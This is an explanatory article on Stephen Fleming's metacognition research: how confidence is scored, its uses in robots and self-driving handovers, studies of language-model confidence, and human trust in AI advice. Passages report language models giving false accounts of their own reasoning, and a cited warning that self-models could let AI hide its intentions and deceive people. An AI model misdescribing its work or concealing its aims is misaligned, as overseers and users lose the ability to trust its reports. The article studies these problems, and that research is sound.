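# Stephen M. Fleming on metacognition and self-awareness in machines

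## What does Fleming mean by metacognition, and how is it measured?

Stephen M. Fleming is Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at University College London, where he leads the Metacognition Group. Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and judge one's own thinking, and Fleming studies it with behavioural experiments, brain imaging and mathematical models. According to *Steve Fleming*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation where he is a fellow, he is also interested in consciousness and suspects it is closely linked to metacognition. His book for general readers, *Know Thyself*, came out in 2021.

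Fleming has commented on machines for more than a decade, usually in passing. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, a short article from September 2014, ends with IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. He discussed self-aware AI in Brain Inspired's *BI 107 Steve Fleming* (2021), a podcast about the book, and overconfident robots in a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *It's not easy being your brain* (2022). In November 2022 he said on UX Podcast's *Metacognition*, a programme for designers, that the aim in robotics was a minimal form of metacognition rather than a self-aware robot. In *Unconscious by default?*, a blog post of 1 December, Fleming (2026) criticised part of the case for treating AI as unconscious by default. In all of these he uses terms from his work on people.

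### Implicit and explicit metacognition

*Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, defines metacognition as the mechanisms "that allow us to form beliefs about other mental operations". Forming such beliefs is monitoring, and using them to steer behaviour is metacognitive control. Fleming's usual example is a student revising for an exam. She monitors her memory when she judges whether she knows the material, and exercises control when she uses that judgement to decide whether to keep studying. If she wrongly decides that she knows it, she stops too early and discovers her mistake in the exam. Fleming distinguishes both monitoring and control from intelligence. People can solve a logic puzzle and still misjudge whether they solved it, and their accuracy in judging themselves on such puzzles correlates with their accuracy in judging themselves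 elsewhere, not with IQ.

The student is thinking consciously about herself, but much self-monitoring happens without conscious thought. People automatically adjust their posture when they step onto a moving escalator, and they lurch on a broken one because they make the same adjustment. Fleming told UX Podcast that his three-year-old son stumbled on moving escalators because he had not yet learned to adjust, while Fleming himself stumbled on stationary ones. He compares this automatic self-monitoring to an autopilot that works outside awareness until an error prompts the conscious thought that one has gone off track.

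Implicit metacognition is automatic. Explicit metacognition is conscious reflection that a person can report to others, which Fleming also calls self-awareness. The two seem to develop at different ages. According to Harvard Gazette, researchers have measured a low-level form of metacognition in six-month-old infants, while children under three or four are notoriously bad at knowing whether they know an answer. Explicit metacognition may be unique to humans, though Brain Science's *Stephen Fleming*, another interview about the book, describes it as resting on building blocks that other species share.

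Some psychologists refuse to call the automatic kind metacognition. Fleming told UX Podcast that he thought this was "just a semantic debate". He may be dismissing it too quickly, because his own review makes a distinction that is more than verbal. He writes there that sensitivity to uncertainty is not by itself evidence of metacognition. The uncertainty has to concern the system's own judgement or action. Unconscious processes can meet that condition. About a tenth of a second after someone makes a mistake in a speeded task, before any feedback, scalp electrodes pick up a signal called the error-related negativity, and researchers think its source in the brain can operate without awareness. The escalator is a harder case, because the lean may be only a prediction about the ground.

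### Testing without speech

Animals cannot describe their doubts, so experimenters test whether they act on them. The psychologist David Smith taught a dolphin called Natua to press one lever after a low-pitched sound and another after a high-pitched one, with a fish for each correct choice. Some sounds were hard to classify, so Smith added a third lever that brought up an easier trial. Natua learned to press it only when the sounds were difficult, and the longer he wavered between the two main levers, the more likely he was to opt out. Smith concluded that Natua was recognising his own lack of knowledge. Macaques later behaved similarly, but capuchin monkeys did not. Macaques, and even rats, also pass a betting version, in which the animal either stakes its reward on the choice it has just made or takes a small guaranteed snack.

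Fleming considered it unsettled whether animals have metacognition. In Scientific American, he noted that people rely heavily on the anterior prefrontal cortex when they judge their own thinking, but monkeys have a smaller one and rats have none. He said metacognition might have evolved in more than one form, with humans and other animals sharing an implicit feeling of uncertainty and perhaps only humans having conscious self-knowledge.

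His 2024 review gives a better reason, which is that an animal could opt out either because it registers that the sound is unclear or because it registers that it is likely to choose wrongly, and the lever press looks the same in both cases. Recording from neurons does not separate the two explanations. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), whose experiment Fleming discusses, found that monkeys opted out when activity in a parietal area was intermediate, even when the stimulus on the screen stayed the same, so the decision depended on something inside the monkey as well as on the stimulus. But Fleming interprets that activity as certainty about the outside world, which could support a judgement about the self without being one.

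Another, older worry is that animals just learn which stimuli go with which lever. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review from December 2024, finds no test entirely free of non-metacognitive explanations, but reports a consensus that simple association cannot account for all of the behaviour. In experiments by Nicholson and colleagues (2021), which Fleming also reviews, people who were better at working out what others think had confidence ratings that tracked their accuracy more closely. No such link appeared when the same kind of task used an animal-style gamble, which is a further reason for caution about bets, since they may not measure the same ability as spoken ratings.

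Language models pose a related problem because they can produce convincing introspective remarks from memorised text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore uses methods inspired by the animal research.

### A decision, then a confidence rating

In BrainFacts' *Brain, Think on Thyself*, Fleming describes the standard way to measure metacognition in people. A participant decides whether a striped patch tilts left or right, which is a judgement about the world. They then rate their confidence in that decision, which is a judgement about themselves. The experimenter repeats this for hundreds of trials, sometimes thousands, and checks whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy.

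Asking people a single question at the end of a task is not enough to measure metacognition. Katyal and Fleming (2024) illustrate this in *The future of metacognition research* with a questionnaire that asks people how their memory compares with a year ago. Someone with a good memory and good insight into it will give a high rating, but so may someone with a bad memory and no insight into it.

An invented example shows what the repeated ratings add. Three people answer ten questions each, and each gets seven right.

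| Answerer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 70% |

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish two properties. Calibration is the match between average stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A and B are both calibrated, and C is overconfident by 23.5 percentage points. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B has none, because B's ratings don't show which three answers are wrong, while A's show this clearly.

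Strictly, C's ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, since every correct answer got 95% and every wrong one 90%. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme example, with 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones, and count it as perfect sensitivity with poor calibration. Someone with a long record of C's answers could use the gap to tell right answers from wrong ones. But someone who took the ratings at face value would act on C's wrong answers almost as readily as on the correct ones, so in practice only A is usefully sensitive.

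Averages also make A look better calibrated than it is. All the answers that A rated at 85% were right and all those it rated at 35% were wrong, so it was underconfident in its right answers and overconfident in its wrong ones. The Brier score, which Fleming and Lau borrow from research on forecasting, captures these errors. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A scores about 0.05, B 0.21 and C 0.24. B scores better than C even though its ratings are useless for choosing between answers.

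### D-prime, meta-d-prime and their ratio

One drawback of sensitivity as a measure of self-knowledge is that it improves when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau explain why with the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options and gets half the answers right by luck. Introspection could not pick out the lucky guesses, because nothing in the person's mind distinguishes them from the unlucky ones. How well people can judge their answers therefore depends on how much information went into those answers, and a comparison between a strong performer and a weak one has to allow for that.

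The correction comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell signals apart in noise. Suppose left-tilted and right-tilted patches each produce an inner signal that varies from trial to trial, so the signals form two overlapping bell curves. D-prime, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the observer is guessing. When d′ is 2, an observer with no bias towards either answer gets about 84% right.

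Maniscalco and Lau devised meta-d-prime (meta-d′), the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. Suppose a participant has a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.2. The participant gets 84% of the answers right, but the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge who gets about 73% right. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, which here is 0.6, meaning that about 40% of the evidence behind the decisions did not reach the confidence ratings. A weaker performer with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 would have lower sensitivity but a higher efficiency of 0.9. A ratio of 1 is the theoretical ideal, though people can exceed it if they receive more information between the decision and the rating.

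The ratio has become the field's gold standard, but it has problems. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures using six large datasets. To test their validity, he lowered confidence on a few correct trials and raised it on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid ones should; in one dataset meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.72 when he altered 6% of the trials. But many measures depended strongly on task performance, and most had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score on one occasion was a weak guide to their score on another. Katyal and Fleming add that a habit of giving high confidence ratings can inflate the ratio. Small differences in efficiency probably deserve little weight. Katyal and Fleming also complain that the approach misses slower kinds of self-knowledge, such as a student's belief that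 she is no good at physics, and judgements about feelings, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

### Why self-judgements can be wrong

Participants in these experiments rate what Fleming calls propositional confidence, which is confidence in one's own decision or action, including one not yet taken. An example is a person's confidence that "I will remember this word." Fleming distinguishes propositional confidence from uncertainty about things in the world, such as the exact angle of a line.

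Another invented example shows the difference. An observer estimates that a line tilts 5 degrees clockwise of vertical, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the question is whether the line tilts clockwise of vertical, about 84% of the observer's belief falls on the "yes" side, so "yes" deserves about 84% confidence. If the question is instead whether the line tilts more than 4 degrees clockwise, the estimate and its uncertainty are the same, but "yes" deserves only about 58% confidence. In the notation of Fleming's review, this confidence is p(a = d | ŝ), the probability that the answer a matches the true state of affairs d, given the observer's estimate ŝ.

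Bang and Fleming (2018) ran a similar experiment in a brain scanner, using drifting dots instead of a line and a boundary that appeared after the dots. Activity in visual and parietal areas varied with the clarity of the motion, while activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, further forward in the brain, varied with confidence in the choice. Fleming concedes that they did not measure sensory uncertainty directly in the brain, so the results separate it from confidence less clearly than they seem to.

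Confidence often diverges from performance, so it is not a plain readout of the evidence. People expect to remember words better when they study them in a larger font, but they don't. False feedback about how participants compared with others shifted their confidence without changing their accuracy or speed. Disgusted faces, shown too briefly for participants to notice, altered confidence in an unrelated judgement about moving dots. Disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can change metacognition without affecting performance on the task.

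Fleming argues that people have no direct access to the processes that produce their answers. They infer how well they are doing from cues such as speed and ease, using a self-model, which is a set of largely implicit beliefs about how their own minds work. They judge other people in a similar way, from behaviour. The cues are usually helpful but sometimes misleading, so a self-judgement can be wrong when the answer is right, or the reverse.

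Some researchers think confidence doesn't need this extra machinery because it is inherent in the decision itself, and Fleming grants that this may be true in simple opt-out tasks. Others question whether confidence estimates the chance of being right, since it often follows perceptual illusions, and people feel more or less sure of aesthetic preferences, where "right" is hard to define. They propose that confidence instead reflects how likely a person would be to make the same choice again.

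The scoring works whichever side is correct, and it works on machines. Calibration requires a list of answers, a key and a confidence figure for each answer; meta-d′ in its usual form also requires a task with two options. Neither requires assumptions about what the answerer is made of or whether it experiences anything. But a good score doesn't show what produced the confidence figures, much as Natua's third lever didn't. Fleming's review includes one artificial case, a neural network that Webb and colleagues (2023) trained to recognise digits and estimate its confidence in each answer. The network developed a bias also found in people, in which evidence for a choice affects confidence more than evidence against it. Servajean and Servajean have since calculated meta-d′ for three large language models.

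## Does Fleming think machines should be built to monitor and explain themselves?

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, attached a confidence rating to each answer and used the rating to decide whether to hit the buzzer. In Scientific American in 2014, Fleming compared this to human self-knowledge and suggested that some computers "may embody a form of metacognition". Watson also computed its rating faster than its opponents could tell whether they knew the answer, and Fleming thought this speed gave it the advantage it needed to win.

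The rating mattered because a contestant who buzzes and answers wrongly loses the value of the clue. Ignoring the opponents and the current scores, a player with probability p of being right on a $1,000 clue gains an average of 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars by buzzing, which is positive only if p is above one half. A machine with all of Watson's knowledge but no way to tell its good answers from its bad ones would have lost much of its winnings. In the terms Fleming uses for people, the rating is monitoring and the decision to buzz is control, though neither required Watson to reflect on anything. The rating also meets the condition he set in his 2024 review, because it concerned Watson's own answer.

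### A car in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

By 2022 Fleming was recommending something similar for robots. He told the audience at the talk covered by Harvard Gazette that nobody would want an overconfident self-driving car, and in November he explained the problem on UX Podcast. Developers train a driving system on a particular set of data, so when the car enters a neighbourhood it has never driven in, it is hard for the system to make well-calibrated predictions about what the sensors are picking up. He complained that the software of the time often misclassified something with high confidence and would "just plough on regardless". He wanted the system to give a graded estimate of its confidence, recognise when it could not interpret the situation reliably, and then either shut down or hand control back to a person.

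This is the minimal, implicit metacognition that Fleming wanted instead of a self-aware robot, though he allowed that one might arrive some day. He described a human version of the same danger on the podcast. People with dementia may not realise their memory is failing, and so may keep driving when they should stop.

An invented example shows why the quality of the confidence estimate matters. A car that would make 50 errors at 1,000 junctions if left to itself hands 80 of those junctions over to a person. If its confidence is informative, those 80 junctions might include 40 of the 50 errors. If its confidence is random, they would include only about 4, because the error rate there would be the same as at the other junctions.

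| | Informative confidence | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 80 | 80 |
| Car errors avoided | 40 | 4 |
| Car errors left in the other 920 junctions | 10 (1.1%) | 46 (5%) |
| Unnecessary handovers | 40 | 76 |
| Total errors if the person mishandles one handover in ten | 18 | 54 |

Handing control to the person at random does not change the car's error rate at the junctions it still handles. If the person makes mistakes too, random handovers are worse than none.

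The car also needs a threshold for handing over, and that threshold works as intended only if the car's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose it hands over whenever its confidence is below 70%, but in the new neighbourhood all its ratings are 20 points too high. The ratings still rank the junctions correctly from safest to most dangerous, but the car now hands over only those where its chance of being right is below 50%, and drives through many that it should have passed to a person. Fleming's proposal therefore relies on the confidence estimate in unfamiliar places, where he acknowledged that a good estimate is hardest to get.

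Caution can also mean handing many decisions to people. *Careful Judge* (2026) describes a method that refers uncertain cases to a person to keep errors below a chosen limit. In one test, a small vision-language model (which takes in both images and text) had to decide whether to dispatch a robot on a task. With the limit set at 5%, the method kept the average error rate just under it but referred about half of the cases. A stronger model would presumably refer fewer. However, the test used the benchmark's answer key in place of a person, so the helper never made a mistake.

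In a preliminary study of semi-autonomous driving, covered in the RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019), participants spent about 70% of the automated time looking away from the road on the first day and 80% by the fifth. An emergency handover on the fourth day did not reverse the trend. The RAC Foundation's *The future of autonomous driving requires support for driver* describes drivers struggling to gauge the feel of the controls when they took over a moving car, and suggests that they need time to recover their awareness of the situation. They won't have that time if the car detects in the middle of a junction that it can't handle the situation. Of Fleming's two options, stopping looks safer there, provided the car has somewhere to stop.

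More encouragingly, drivers kept the car straightest when severe weather caused an emergency handover, perhaps because the danger made them more alert. If so, drivers might take over better when the car tells them why it is handing over, although a single preliminary study is weak evidence.

Fleming also described a use for self-monitoring that involves no handover. A chess program may get no feedback on its play until the game ends, so programmers have it assign values to positions along the way. He thinks metacognition does something similar for people in open-ended work. A few paragraphs into writing a paper, he may decide that it is rubbish and start again, long before any reader tells him so. Songbirds seem to have a simple version of this ability. When experimenters play a bird a mistake in what sounds like its own song, its dopamine signal dips, as it would after a disappointing reward.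 Fleming said in 2022 that coping without outside feedback often set people apart from the AI of the day. That remark is now dated because language models routinely check and revise their own work, but the need for self-monitoring has grown as they take on longer tasks.

### What the Oxford experiments tested

Fleming told UX Podcast that he was working with the Oxford Robotics Institute on collaboration based on confidence, and that the institute's interests included self-driving cars. The experiments that followed used simulated robots, and the first measured people's confidence.

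In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues had 100 people steer two simulated robots through a narrow gap, for six seconds each. One robot responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants chose the robot they thought was more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers excluded 20 people for poor performance or for giving nearly the same rating every time, and combined the rest into 3,160 virtual pairs, whose members never met. When the members of a pair disagreed, the researchers used the more confident member's answer.

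On average, this rule beat the better member of the pair. It did worse than the better member when the two differed in success rate by more than about eight percentage points, and also when both had poor "calibration". The researchers' measure of calibration is actually one of metacognitive sensitivity, so it doesn't capture whether a person's ratings are too high overall. In the invented example from the previous section, answerer C gives 90% even when wrong, while A gives 85% when right. The rule would therefore select C's answer in every disagreement, even though C would get a perfect score on the researchers' measure.

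The tests also exaggerate the certainty of the results, because each of the 80 people appears in 79 pairs and the tests treat those pairs as if they were independent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that two people who actually talk to each other may defer to status, or to whoever seems more competent.

The same rule can settle disagreements between a person and a machine. In a follow-up with Fleming, *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) tested it with 100 participants on a simulated mission. *Is Confidence All You Need?*, a paper on the same approach, found that people often handle disagreements with an AI badly and that following the more confident party significantly improved joint decisions. It also found that a poorly calibrated AI was more likely to lead people to change their decisions for the worse. These findings support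 Fleming's view that a machine's confidence is worth getting right. They are less help with the car, which first has to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar.

### Explanations from machines and from people

A passenger can tell from a confidence rating that the car may be wrong, but not why. Per Axbom, a host of UX Podcast, summarised *Know Thyself* as describing AI as unconscious and inexplicable. Researchers in explainable AI try to fix the second problem by having systems give reasons for their outputs. People seem to set the standard here, since they can usually say why they did something.

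People are not very good at explaining themselves either. On Fleming's account, they infer how well they are doing from cues, and they may infer their reasons in the same way. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Their explanations were sincere and sounded much like explanations of real choices.

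A machine that explains itself as people do may give a fluent but false account, and language models have done this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing but developed its own method of adding.

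Models can misdescribe their own behaviour as well. In December 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked four leading models for their favourite animal, ten times each in fresh chats, and got "octopus" 37 times out of 40. His blog post, *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), reports that the models wrongly predicted what they would say if he asked his questions in a different order. This was an informal test of the models' predictions of their answers, which are easier to check than their reasons.

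Explanations can still be useful, but someone has to test them. If a lending system gives low income as its reason for refusing a loan, an auditor can raise the income in the application, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Fleming seems to take a similar view in his December 2026 post, where he writes that people will need to understand AI systems "in psychological and computational terms", through a science that is still recognisably psychology. Psychologists record what participants say about themselves, but they also check it against how the participants behave.

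### Building self-awareness into machines, or protecting it in people

*Know Thyself* presents a choice between trying to build self-awareness into machines and designing the interfaces between people and machines to strengthen the self-awareness people already have.

Some researchers would take the first route much further. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues want AI to have metacognitive strategies modelled on human wisdom, including intellectual humility and taking other perspectives. That is much more than estimating whether the car has misread a junction. Ackerman notes that metacognition helps a system to learn and decide, but could also let it hide its intentions and deceive people. A detailed model of its own aims gives a system much more scope for deception than a confidence estimate for a junction, which seems a strong argument for stopping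 at the minimal version where that is enough. On the podcast, Fleming gave a different reason for restraint. He did not think scientists should necessarily build in what machines lack for consciousness, even if they worked out what it was.

The case for the second route is that people may lose the habit of reflecting on their own decisions if machines do more of the judging. Fleming thinks the harm would go beyond accuracy, because he links reflection to autonomy. He told UX Podcast that a self-aware person can make a choice and also endorse it, meaning they want to be doing what they are doing. He credited philosophers with the idea that such endorsement may be central to what people ordinarily call free will. On this view, someone who accepts a machine's recommendation without thinking may make a good decision that is not fully their own.

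That seems too strong. An airline passenger leaves every decision about the flight to the pilot but loses no important autonomy, because the passenger chose the arrangement and could defend it. Fleming's worry has more force when nobody chose to delegate, as when a series of small recommendations gradually replaces a person's own judgement. Evidence that this erodes reflection is harder to find. The drivers in the RAC Foundation's study paid less and less attention to the road, but this doesn't show that they lost insight into themselves.

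The two routes are compatible when a car hands over control, which works best if the car detects its own limits and the driver can tell whether they are fit to take over. They conflict when person and machine disagree. According to *Is Confidence All You Need?*, following whichever party is more confident gives better decisions than leaving the decision to the person. This rule uses human self-awareness, because it needs the person's confidence rating, but the person no longer considers both answers and decides which to stand by. That is probably acceptable in an emergency. For a choice about someone's career or medical treatment, Fleming's account of autonomy is a reason to leave the final decision to the person, even with some loss of accuracy.

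An interface could still help people take that step well. For instance, it might ask a doctor for a diagnosis and a confidence rating before showing the machine's answer, so that the doctor has their own judgement to compare with it. In a Knowable Magazine interview that BrainFacts republished, Fleming himself said the obvious place to cultivate human metacognition was in education, since schools do not teach it the way they teach maths or history.

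## Would a machine that admits doubt earn the right amount of trust?

Fleming told UX Podcast in November 2022 that people might trust a machine more if it could admit that it did not know something. He said that digital assistants felt brittle at the time, and that language models did some clever things but were easy to break. A user who has seen a system produce nonsense has to wonder whether its next answer is nonsense too. If the system often says it is unsure, the user has more reason to rely on the answers it does give. Fleming presented this as a hypothesis and said "we haven't got much data on it yet", but he noted that people already find someone's confident statements easier to trust when that person also admits doubt.

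Fleming's hypothesis depends on the machine's confidence tracking its accuracy, and on people reading that confidence correctly. In an invented example, a system would get 70 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it replies "I don't know" to 25, including 20 that it would have got wrong. It then gets 65 of the other 75 right, or 87%. Declining 25 at random would leave its accuracy at about 70%, much like the car's random handovers. The system would still sound just as modest, and a user impressed by the modesty would trust it more for no good reason.

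### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

Servajean and Servajean tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′), where 1 is ideal.

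| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

These are respectable scores. The missing-word task also shows why comparisons should allow for performance. GPT-5 was far better than DeepSeek and Mistral at spotting the missing word, which helped raise its meta-d′ to 2.35, against 0.89 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Mistral. The remaining difference in efficiency was too uncertain to be strong evidence that GPT-5 judges itself better. Mistral's efficiency varied considerably between tasks, so a model that judges itself well on one kind of question may not do so on another.

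In a further experiment, the prompt included a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In all three tasks, GPT-5 then needed stronger evidence before giving that answer. The other models usually shifted in the same direction, but by less. This is a form of metacognitive control, although none of the models had the option of declining to answer. The tasks also left little room for models to confidently make things up (hallucination), which is probably the failure users worry about most.

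Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They asked 20 models, the newest of which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then checked whether a model that said yes did better on a question than a model that said no, as it usually would if each model knew its own strengths. The association was tiny, averaging 0.037 for one set of factual questions and 0.072 for a set of mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the association disappeared on every benchmark except that mathematics set.

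Moran and Whiting concluded that models have some knowledge of what language models in general can do, but little knowledge of what they themselves can do. Mathematics was an exception, because models trained to reason step by step often solved the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting discount this result because they were looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on attempting the problem.

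That seems too strict for Fleming's hypothesis. A user wants to know whether an answer is right, and attempting the problem is a good way for a system to find out. People in the standard confidence experiments also rate their confidence after making a decision. It doesn't matter much to the user if all models share the same sense of which questions are hard, as long as that sense is accurate.

Unfortunately, the models' confidence was often inaccurate where it mattered. On the factual questions, the difficulty implied by their confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty, but this fell to 0.23 among questions that divided the models. The models were better at recognising questions that nearly all of them would get right or wrong than at ranking the difficulty of the ones in between.

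Moran and Whiting also asked one model per benchmark the confidence question 20 times (two models for the factual set) and used the share of yeses to predict whether it would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.47 for Gemini Flash on the legal questions. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.79 using the question and surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "wait". The question text alone was enough for 0.66, so not all of the classifier's accuracy came from the model's hesitation. Still, the reasoning contained useful signs of doubt that were missing from the final yes or no.

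People are not a very high standard to compare models with. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence ratings can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's internal probabilities for its possible answers usually separate them better than the confidence it states, so part of the problem is how models communicate their confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. It also cites evidence that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them.

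Training may partly explain why models don't express doubt more often. Steyvers and Peters point out that developers tune models to human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers without hedges. Moran and Whiting blame reward schemes that give credit only for correct answers. Under such a scheme, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Watson had a better incentive on *Jeopardy!*, where it lost money for wrong answers.

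### Training models to state their confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) changed the training reward. They estimated a model's internal confidence from how consistently it answered the same question over many attempts, and called its stated confidence faithful if it matched that estimate.

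During training, the model attached a confidence figure to each sentence of its answer and then predicted what share of those figures were faithful. Answers with above-average faithfulness received extra weight, which was multiplied by 2 − (predicted share − actual share)². A correct prediction therefore doubled the weight, while predicting 90% when the actual share was 50% multiplied it by 1.84.

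Training on 2,000 questions raised the faithfulness scores of two small open models, averaged over ten datasets on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them. Models' tendency not to express doubt can evidently change with training.

But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should, by the standard of faithfulness, report high confidence in it. Llama trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the metacognitive multiplier, was less faithful (0.77), but its internal confidence better predicted whether it was right, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.26 (lower is better). Users who want to know whether to believe an answer might be better off with the less faithful version. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also right more often, at 78% against 41% for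 the trained Llama and 57% for the trained Qwen.

Developers have released newer models since these studies, and some may assess their own answers more accurately. In the evidence up to early 2026, models' confidence is often informative but not reliable enough for users to take at face value.

### What people assume about a machine's confidence

Most machines give no confidence rating, so people have to guess. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied these guesses in seven preregistered experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. In the first, participants looked for a faint striped patch in one of two noisy images. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. In fact, the researchers generated both agents' choices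 and response times in the same way, from data on earlier human participants.

Participants rated the robot as more confident than the human. The gap was largest in Experiment 2, where both agents responded at machine-like speed, and it persisted in Experiment 3, when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm. The gap was smaller for general knowledge and absent for judgements about emotion.

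| Experiment | Participants | Task | Machine's rating | Person's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the patch | 54.18 | 45.65 | 8.53 |
| 2 | 109 | Find the patch, at machine-like speed | 64.15 | 52.08 | 12.07 |
| 3 | 56 | Find the patch, with no pictures of the agents | 56.83 | 48.04 | 8.79 |
| 4 | 59 | Choose the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.15 | 59.12 | 4.03 |
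| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 (not significant) |

Participants did pay attention to the agents' behavior. They rated quick answers as more confident, and they gave higher ratings on easy trials when the agent was right but not when it was wrong, a pattern also found in people's own confidence. The gap between robot and person narrowed as they watched but did not close.

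Although the averages for emotion were equal, participants rated whichever they watched second, the person or the algorithm, about 4 points higher. Some said afterwards that the other people's choices had surprised them, which suggests that seeing human mistakes made the algorithm look better.

Experiment 7 tested whether beliefs about accuracy could produce such a gap. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both about 65% accurate. Participants rated the confidence of the algorithm with the better record at 58.88 and the other's at 55.13. A reputation for accuracy can make identical behaviour look more confident, but a 25-point difference in accuracy moved the ratings by less than 4 points, so reputation may not explain the whole gap between machines and people.

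In Experiment 5, participants chose an image and could change their minds after seeing which one a person or an algorithm had chosen. When the advice contradicted them, they switched about 30% of the time overall, and the odds of switching were roughly four times as high for the algorithm's advice as for the person's. Colombatto and Fleming take this to suggest that perceived confidence affects advice-taking. However, they did not ask participants in this experiment how confident the adviser seemed. Participants also rated the algorithm as more competent, so they may have switched because they expected it to be right.

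A gap between two ratings could also mean that people underestimate other people, rather than overestimate machines. In Experiment 2, the neural network that supplied both agents' accuracy was right between 60% and 75% of the time on average. The robot's rating of 64 looks closer to that than the person's 52. But the scale ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident", rather than from chance to certainty, so it is hard to say which rating was more accurate.

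The results also may not apply to chatbots because the participants were paid online volunteers watching "robots" and "algorithms" do simple tasks. The researchers registered the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since. More importantly, the machines never stated their confidence, so the experiments show what people assume when a machine gives no rating. They don't directly test Fleming's hypothesis about what happens when it gives one.

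### Seeing ChatGPT as intelligent or conscious

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to compare the populations of countries and showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was no better than their own judgement.

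Participants also rated how far ChatGPT was capable of various mental states. Those who credited it with more intelligence, including abilities such as memory and reasoning, were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. The researchers found strong evidence against a positive link between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and taking its advice. Yet people who saw it as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general. Reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people take the advice.

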